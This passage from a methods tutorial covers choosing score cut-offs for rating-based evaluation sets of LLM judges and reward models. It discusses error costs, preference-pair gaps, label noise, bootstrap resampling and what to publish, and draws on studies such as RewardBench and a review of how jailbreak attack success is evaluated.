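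The mine's operators don't know how much copper a rock contains and have only a sensor reading. They therefore need a second cut-off, the reading above which they should accept a rock. Dirks and Poole choose the one that gives the highest total profit on rocks with known copper content. A developer using ratings likewise needs a standard for the true quality of a response and a cut-off for the noisy score.

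To find the cut-off for the score, let A be the cost of accepting a bad response, R the cost of rejecting a good one and p the probability that a response is good. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and rejecting it has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is cheaper when

p > A / (A + R).

If accepting a bad response is four times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the developer should accept a response only if it has at least an 80% chance of being good.

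Suppose that a response is good if its true score is at least 5. Three raters score each response. As before, single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the reliability is 0.74 and the sample average is 4.5. The table gives the score at which a response reaches the required probability of being good, allowing for regression to the mean.

| Which mistake costs more | Required probability of being good | Cut-off for the average score |
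|---|---|---|
| Accepting a bad response, by four times | 80% | 5.85 |
| Neither | 50% | 5.2 |
| Rejecting a good response, by four times | 20% | 4.5 |

The definition of a good response is the same in all three rows, but the cut-off score varies by more than a point. The highest cut-off suits a developer selecting examples of safe medical advice to train on. The lowest suits a developer choosing responses for a person to check, since that person can still reject the bad ones.

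An evaluation set usually has to measure both kinds of mistake, so a cut-off that avoids only one of them can distort the result. The developer can first define good quality by weighing the harm each kind of mistake does, for example as the level at which showing a response is better than showing none. They can then choose the score cut-off that makes wrong labels least likely.

### Making preferred and rejected pairs from scores

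Reward models train on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Developers can make these pairs from ratings by treating the response with the higher score as the preferred one. The cut-off is then the minimum gap between the two scores, and developers drop pairs with a smaller gap.

*NUBIA* (Kane, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2020) describes a cut-off used in the annual machine translation evaluation, whose organizers also test automatic measures of translation quality against human scores. In 2017, at least 15 people scored each translation in the test, and the organizers compared the automatic scores directly with the human averages. In 2018 and 2019 they had fewer ratings per translation, so they used pairs of translations instead. They counted one translation as better than another if its average human score was more than 25 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, and an automatic measure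 did well if it put such pairs in the same order. According to the paper, raters used the points 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, so the gap had to be larger than one step.

How well a 25-point rule works depends on the number of ratings. If single ratings have a standard deviation of s around the true score, the gap between two averages of k ratings has a standard deviation of s√(2/k). Suppose s is 20 points and two translations are equally good. With one rating each, their scores will differ by more than 25 points 38% of the time, and the rule will wrongly count the higher-scoring one as better. With four ratings each, this happens 8% of the time, and with 15 it almost never happens. A developer should therefore require a larger gap when there are fewer ratings. The right gap can also depend on the format, since raters in the study by Broukhim and colleagues picked a winner at smaller gaps for audio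 than for text.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *COIG-P*, chose the minimum score gap between paired answers by experiment. They collected about 92,000 queries in Chinese, had 15 language models answer them and had eight of those models score the answers. They then formed pairs of answers to 1,000 of the queries and, for each minimum gap they tested, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the pairs that met it. Performance on a benchmark of Chinese tasks generally rose until the minimum gap reached 2.0 points and then gradually fell.

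One would expect a rise followed by a fall. With a small minimum gap, many pairs are in the wrong order or contain answers of almost equal quality. A larger minimum removes them but leaves fewer pairs, and those that remain may be too easy to teach the model much. The experiment doesn't show whether the fall came from having fewer pairs or easier ones, because the number of pairs shrank as the minimum gap grew. If having too few pairs caused the fall, a larger minimum might work better with all 92,000 queries.

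Wu and colleagues used a minimum score gap of 2.0 for the full dataset of about a million pairs. Two postgraduate students checked 240 of these pairs and judged that in 90.8% of them the preferred answer was correct and better than the rejected one. The share was 95% for code and ordinary conversation but only 85% for mathematics, so a single minimum gap didn't work equally well for every subject. The value of 2.0 comes from one model and from scores given by language models, so it isn't a general recommendation. With human ratings from 1 to 7, a gap of 2 would cover a third of the scale.

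### What is lost by keeping only two classes

Splitting scores into two classes makes their relationship to other variables harder to detect. If human scores and an LLM judge's ratings follow a joint normal distribution, splitting the human scores at their median multiplies the correlation by 0.80, so a correlation of 0.60 falls to 0.48. The loss of statistical precision is roughly the same as from discarding a third of the data. With a 70-to-30 split, as in AVA, the factor is 0.76.

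Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove what looks like the opposite for comparisons. In their setting, raters say which of two items is better and by how much, for example "slightly" or "strongly". With enough comparisons, counting wins ranks the items more accurately than adding up these graded answers.

Their result follows from how they assume people answer. In their model, a rater gives a verdict k, which is positive if the first item wins and negative if the second does, and whose size is the strength of the preference. With γ for the true difference between the items, the probability of k is proportional to

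exp(φ(sign(k)γ) + ψ(k)).

The function φ increases with its argument, so a better item wins more often. The function ψ sets how common each strength is, with the same value for k and −k. The true difference γ affects only which item wins, so once we know the winner, the stated strength gives no further information about how far apart the items are. Including it only adds noise.

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the better item, and that each rater reports a strength of 1 or 4 with equal probability, whichever item they prefer. With 100 raters, counting wins puts the items in the wrong order about 2% of the time, while adding up the strengths reported for each item does so about 4% of the time. A few raters who report a 4 for the worse item can outweigh a larger number who report a 1 for the better one. Counting wins has a larger advantage when the strengths vary more.

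Real raters probably express stronger preferences when the difference is larger, in which case counting only wins discards useful information. This may be why the reward model in HelpSteer2-Preference that used the strength of preferences scored higher than the one that used only the winner.

Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on MovieLens. For each pair of popular films, they calculated the difference between the ratings of each user who had rated both, and dropped the ties. They used 70% of these differences to predict which film people preferred and the other 30% to check the prediction. Counting wins was more accurate than adding up the differences, and the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance. But they scored each prediction by how many of the remaining users preferred the predicted film, regardless of how strongly. Counting wins estimates exactly this quantity, so the test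 favoured that method.

The theorem also doesn't justify using a cut-off to label single ratings good or bad. Ignoring the strength of a comparison keeps the order of the two items, but a cut-off removes the order of items on the same side. With the six responses, a cut-off of 5 leaves only nine of the 15 pairs in order. A developer who needs yes-or-no labels should store the original scores alongside the labels, since another project may need a different cut-off or the order of the responses.

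## Checking whether the evaluation's results depend on the cut-off

Moving the cut-off changes some labels, which can change how hard the test is, how well an LLM judge does on it, and which of two judges looks better. Suppose one LLM judge accepts R1 to R4 from the table of six responses, and a stricter one accepts only R1. The labels come from the average ratings.

| Cut-off | Positive responses | Lenient judge matches | Strict judge matches |
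|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The judges' verdicts are the same in every row, yet each judge scores perfectly at one cut-off and at chance at another. A developer who reported only one row would be presenting an effect of the chosen cut-off as a difference in quality between the judges.

### Eight evaluators and the same responses

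In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers that tested language models' safeguards to study how researchers decide whether a response is harmful. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an automatic evaluator.

The researchers then ran eight evaluators from those papers on the same 2,080 responses from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One evaluator searched for phrases typical of refusals, three were classifiers and four were prompts for an LLM judge. One of the researchers also labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand and judged 48 of them (4.6%) harmful. On those 1,040 responses, the share that an evaluator counted as harmful for one of the models ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

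All eight evaluators agreed on nearly 90% of the responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled harmful.

The cut-off had a large effect on the results from one LLM judge, which scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%. Counting only scores of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3% and lowered the judge's kappa with the human labels from 0.65 to 0.31. The rate of 4.6% equals the human rate, but only because the judge's errors cancelled out. It missed 16 of the 48 responses that the researcher had labelled harmful and flagged 16 that the researcher had not.

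One judge scored responses from 0 to 10. Its scores clustered at 0 and 10, so the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cut-off tested. These stable results are not necessarily correct. At its usual cut-off, the judge flagged 24 responses that the researcher had labelled harmless.

In one comparison, the choice of evaluator changed which model looked more robust:

| Share of responses counted as harmful | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
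|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Classifier from the HarmBench benchmark | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Only the difference in the last row remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons. The reversal came from errors by the evaluators, not from a cut-off, so a developer who checked only a range of cut-offs would have missed them. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 harmful responses from Llama 3, 14 of them to requests for misinformation. The moderation service flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the researcher had labelled harmless, 32 of which were refusals, mostly of requests about weapons.

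Large differences were more robust. The researchers used two techniques to get past the models' refusals, and all eight evaluators agreed on which one worked far more often, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the evaluator. The human labels are a useful reference, but they come from one person and don't settle which responses were harmful.

### Search results cut at every possible score

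Researchers who evaluate search engines have people judge how relevant documents are to a topic, then rank the engines by how well they find the relevant ones. In Roitero's *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), ten crowd workers scored each of 4,269 topic-document pairs, covering 18 topics, from 0 to 100. The study tried all 100 possible cut-offs between "relevant" and "not relevant", and measured how well each worker's label agreed with the majority of the other nine.

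Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21 when any score above 0 counted as relevant, and 0.51 when only a score of 100 did. It was highest at a cut-off of 58, where scores of 59 or more counted as relevant. Measured reliability therefore varied widely with the cut-off, even though the workers and their scores were the same.

Choosing the cut-off with the highest agreement between workers can produce labels that contain no information. For two topics, this gave a cut-off of 99. No worker had given any document 100, so every document counted as "not relevant" and the workers agreed perfectly. For one of these topics, other methods gave a cut-off of about 60 or below 50.

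The cut also affected how well two sets of expert judgments matched. Experts had originally given the documents yes-or-no labels, and other experts later judged some of them again on a four-level scale. Roitero cut the four-level judgments in each possible place and compared them with the original labels:

| Counted as relevant | Alpha, 805 documents judged by both groups | Alpha, all 4,269 documents |
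|---|---|---|
| Marginally relevant or better | 0.595 | 0.884 |
| Relevant or better | 0.136 | 0.625 |
| Highly relevant only | −0.356 | 0.220 |

The original experts had accepted marginally relevant documents, so disagreement grew as the cut-off became stricter. The last column is higher because it treats unjudged documents as "not relevant", and most of these add agreement automatically.

The order of the search engines depended much less on the cut. Different methods of choosing one cut for the whole collection gave cuts from 52 to 59. Kendall's tau between the resulting ranking of engines and the one from the original expert labels was always between 0.75 and 0.77. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.76 means that 88% of pairs of engines were in the same order. Choosing a separate cut for each topic gave a tau between 0.70 and 0.77. But Roitero reports rankings only for the cuts these methods chose,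 so the results don't show whether the order would be similar with a cut of 10 or 90.

### Why clear cases make an easy test

A developer who drops the middling responses removes the hardest ones to classify. Suppose an LLM judge's scores correlate at 0.60 with human scores, the two are jointly normal, and the judge accepts every response it scores above its own median.

| Responses in the test | Accuracy |
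|---|---|
| All, divided at the median human score | 70% |
| Top and bottom quarters | 81% |
| Top and bottom tenths | 90% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. Only the choice of responses differs.

This probably explains much of the high accuracy on CUHK, an early test set for models that judge the attractiveness of photographs. Its makers took 60,000 photographs from the website DPChallenge and kept only those with average scores in the top or bottom 10%, which left 6,000 good and 6,000 bad photographs (Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin, 2014, *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis*). By 2011, methods had passed 90% accuracy, and Marchesotti and colleagues no longer considered the set challenging. On AVA, which comes from the same website but keeps the middling photographs, the newer networks tested by Kao and colleagues in 2016 reached only 72% to 79%.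 The models and class sizes also differed, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the effect of removing middling photographs.

Requiring raters to agree can have the same effect as excluding a band of scores. CUHKPQ, a later set of 17,690 photographs, included a photograph only if at least eight of ten viewers agreed on whether it was good or bad. One method achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.89 to 0.95, which is the probability that it scores a random good photograph above a random bad one. Marchesotti and colleagues report that the good photographs came from photography communities and the bad ones from university students. A model might therefore have done well partly by detecting which source a photograph came from.

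*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect with language-model responses. It presents RewardBench, a test for reward models built partly from MT-Bench responses that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. Each item in that part pairs a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one to the same prompt, and a reward model is right if it prefers the high-scoring one. The table gives the accuracy of four reward models in percent, where guessing would give 50.

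| | 10 against 1 | 9 against 2–5 | 7–8 against 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 28 | 40 | 37 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 100 | 100 | 86.5 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 100 | 100 | 78.4 |
| RM-Gemma-7B | 100 | 95.0 | 67.6 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.4 | 95.0 | 91.9 |

All four models did worst on the set with the narrowest gap, and their ranking also changed. Starling was last or joint last on the two easier sets but first of these four on the hardest. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because FsfairX led Starling by only three pairs out of 68 on the easier sets and trailed by five out of 37 on the hardest. Even if Starling got right every hard pair that FsfairX did, plus five more, an exact significance test would give a p-value of 0.06.

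The bands also tested different abilities. Lambert and colleagues found that very low scores often came from gibberish or repetitive text, so the easiest pairs mainly tested whether a model could recognize a broken response. The hardest pairs differed mostly in style, such as length, so a reward model may do worse on them because it rewards a different style, not because it makes more mistakes.

Pairs made from score bands can also miss a weakness entirely. RewardBench has 134 other pairs in which the rejected response answers a slightly different instruction from the one in the prompt. Starling scored the correct response higher in 31.3% of these, well below the 50% expected by chance.

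Near-perfect scores make it hard to tell good reward models apart. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among leading reward models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse results when researchers used the models to train language models. Easy examples and developers' efforts to do well on the benchmark may both have contributed.

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues chose a way of checking responses for each subject instead of using score bands. For instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", a program tested whether each response complied. For mathematics, they took the most common answer as correct and then checked every example by hand. For factual questions, two language models judged each response separately, and only responses on which they agreed were kept. Requiring agreement can remove difficult cases, as a numeric cut-off can.

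Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but some of the drop comes from the format. A model that scores the correct response above any one wrong response 90% of the time would score it above three of them only 0.9³ = 73% of the time if its errors were independent. RewardBench 2 also includes questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and gets extra credit if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 without these questions, so its averages aren't directly comparable with those for the full benchmark.

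### What wrong labels do to the results

Let a be a system's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong. If the system's errors are independent of the labels' errors, a yes-or-no test will give it a score of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The first part covers correct verdicts on correctly labelled responses. The second covers wrong verdicts that happen to match wrong labels.

Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong. A system that is truly 95% accurate then scores 0.855 + 0.005 = 86%, and one that is truly 90% accurate scores 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. The better system's true error rate is half the other's (5% against 10%), but the measured error rates are 14% and 18%. The gap in accuracy shrinks from five points to four.

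Wrong labels multiply any such gap by 1 − 2e, which is 0.8 here. If both systems judge the same responses, detecting the smaller gap takes about 1.6 times as many responses (1/0.8²). The systems disagree as often as before, but one disagreement in ten now counts in favour of the wrong system.

Wrong labels are rarely spread so evenly, because they are most common near the cut-off. Suppose the 20% of responses closest to the cut-off have labels no better than coin tosses, and all the other labels are right. This again makes 10% of the labels wrong.

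| | Accuracy near the cut-off | Accuracy elsewhere | True overall accuracy | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better system | 80% | 98.75% | 95% | 89% |
| Worse system | 60% | 97.5% | 90% | 88% |

Both systems match half of the random labels, so the test doesn't measure the better system's advantage near the cut-off, and the gap between the two systems' scores falls from five points to one.

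Mistakes that an LLM judge shares with the raters can even make it score higher than a more accurate judge. Suppose the raters wrongly accept 10% of a set of summaries because those summaries are mostly right, and one judge makes exactly the same mistakes. Its true accuracy is 90%, but it scores 100% against the raters' labels. A second judge with a true accuracy of 95%, whose errors are independent of the raters' errors, scores 86%.

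### Trying a range of cut-offs

The easiest check is to repeat the whole analysis with other reasonable cut-offs. A developer should choose the range before seeing which system wins, based on how uncertain the standard is. For example, if three experts put the border of acceptability at 4.25, 4.75 and 5.25, the range should at least cover those values. With three raters, average ratings differ in steps of a third, so cut-offs of 4.7 and 5 give the same labels and only one needs testing. If the developer has dropped responses near the cut-off, they should also repeat the analysis with a narrower exclusion band and with none at all.

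At each cut-off, the developer should record how many responses are positive and report balanced accuracy alongside accuracy, because accuracy can change with the number of positives. A judge that accepted all six responses would be right 67% of the time with a cut-off of 4 and 17% of the time with a cut-off of 6.

If a judge gives scores, its own cut-off should be refitted each time, on responses outside the test. The lenient and strict judges above might rank all six responses identically and differ only in their cut-offs, in which case they would do equally well after refitting.

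If one system leads at every reasonable cut-off, its lead doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off, even if its score changes. If one system leads at some cut-offs and another leads at others, the developer can report what each is good at. One may be better at rejecting useless responses and the other at recognizing excellent ones. Choosing the cut-off that gives the clearest winner would hide this difference.

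### Resampling raters and responses

The bootstrap is one way to estimate whether another panel of raters would have produced the same labels, which trying a range of cut-offs doesn't show. The method is to draw a new panel of the same size at random from the existing raters, allowing the same rater to appear more than once, and recalculate the labels. This works if the existing raters are representative of the pool they came from.

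With Ann, Ben and Cy, there are 27 equally likely draws of three. The table shows how often each response averages at least 5.

| Response | Original label | Draws in which it is positive |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Positive | 27 of 27 |
| R2 | Positive | 20 of 27 |
| R3 | Positive | 20 of 27 |
| R4 | Negative | 7 of 27 |
| R5 | Negative | 1 of 27 |
| R6 | Negative | 0 of 27 |

R1 and R6 keep their labels in every draw, while R2, R3 and R4 change theirs in about a quarter of the draws. These figures probably understate the uncertainty, because with only three raters the bootstrap underestimates the variance of an average by a third.

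In a full analysis, the developer resamples both raters and responses, perhaps 1,000 times, and recalculates the labels and every system's accuracy each time. Both need resampling because the labels depend on which raters were used, and the accuracies also depend on which responses were in the test. The middle 95% of each system's results gives an approximate confidence interval for its accuracy. The developer should also record how often each system wins.

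Each draw should include all of a rater's scores or none of them, because a severe rater is severe on every response. Responses to the same prompt should also stay together. If the developer corrected the scores for severity, they should repeat the correction in every draw.

### Asking fresh raters

Resampling cannot reveal a mistake that the whole panel shares. To find one, the developer needs new raters, preferably with more expertise or time, to judge a random sample of the finished examples. The new raters should see the definition of a positive example, but not the original scores or labels.

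Positive and negative examples need separate samples for re-rating, since one group may contain more label errors than the other. If new raters reject the labels of 12 out of 100 positive examples, the 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate runs from about 7% to 20%. Several new raters should judge each example, so that one rater's mistake doesn't count as an error in the original label.

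If 10% of a test's labels are wrong, a system whose errors are independent of the raters' can't be expected to score above 90%, even if it is perfect. A system that scores clearly higher probably shares some of the raters' mistakes, unless the 10% estimate is too high.

Examples on which automatic evaluators disagree deserve extra checking. In the study by Wan and colleagues, a person could have found 39 of the 48 harmful responses by reading only the 112 disputed ones. But the random sample is still necessary, because all the evaluators can be wrong about the same response.

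### Measures that need no cut-off

If an LLM judge gives scores, a developer can compare them with the average human ratings using a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau, without dividing the responses into classes.

The area under the ROC curve doesn't require a cut-off for the judge's scores, but someone must still decide which human ratings count as positive. Suppose one judge ranks the six responses, from best to worst, R1, R2, R3, R5, R6, R4, and another ranks them R4, R1, R2, R3, R5, R6.

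| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, human cut-off of 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Area under the curve, human cut-off of 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Pairs in the same order as the human averages | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

With a cut-off of 4, R4 is positive, and the first judge wrongly places it below both negative responses. With a cut-off of 5, R4 is negative, and the second judge wrongly places it above all three positive ones. Which judge does better on this measure therefore depends on the human cut-off. The last row doesn't depend on the cut-off, although it leaves out the pair R2 and R3 because their averages are equal.

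Rank correlation measures only how the scores are ordered, so it can't show whether a judge is too lenient for a fixed cut-off. The average difference between the judge's scores and the human ratings, in points on the scale, would show this. A developer who plans to accept or reject responses with the judge needs both measures, plus the judge's accuracy at the chosen cut-off.

### What to publish

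CUHK supplies only the labels "high quality" and "low quality", so nobody can use it to test another cut-off. AVA gives the full distribution of scores for each photograph, which makes that possible. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their definition of harm and report the judge's prompt, model version and cut-off. For an evaluation set made from ratings, a developer should publish:

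- every individual rating, with an anonymous code for the rater and the order in which they rated the responses
- the instructions, the wording of the scale, and any ratings removed or corrected
- the cut-off and exclusion band, the reasons for them, and whether the developer chose them before seeing the results
- the number of positive, negative and dropped responses
- each system's results across the range of cut-offs, with confidence intervals that allow for both raters and responses
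- the share of labels that fresh raters rejected, separately for positive and negative examples
- at least one result that needs no cut-off
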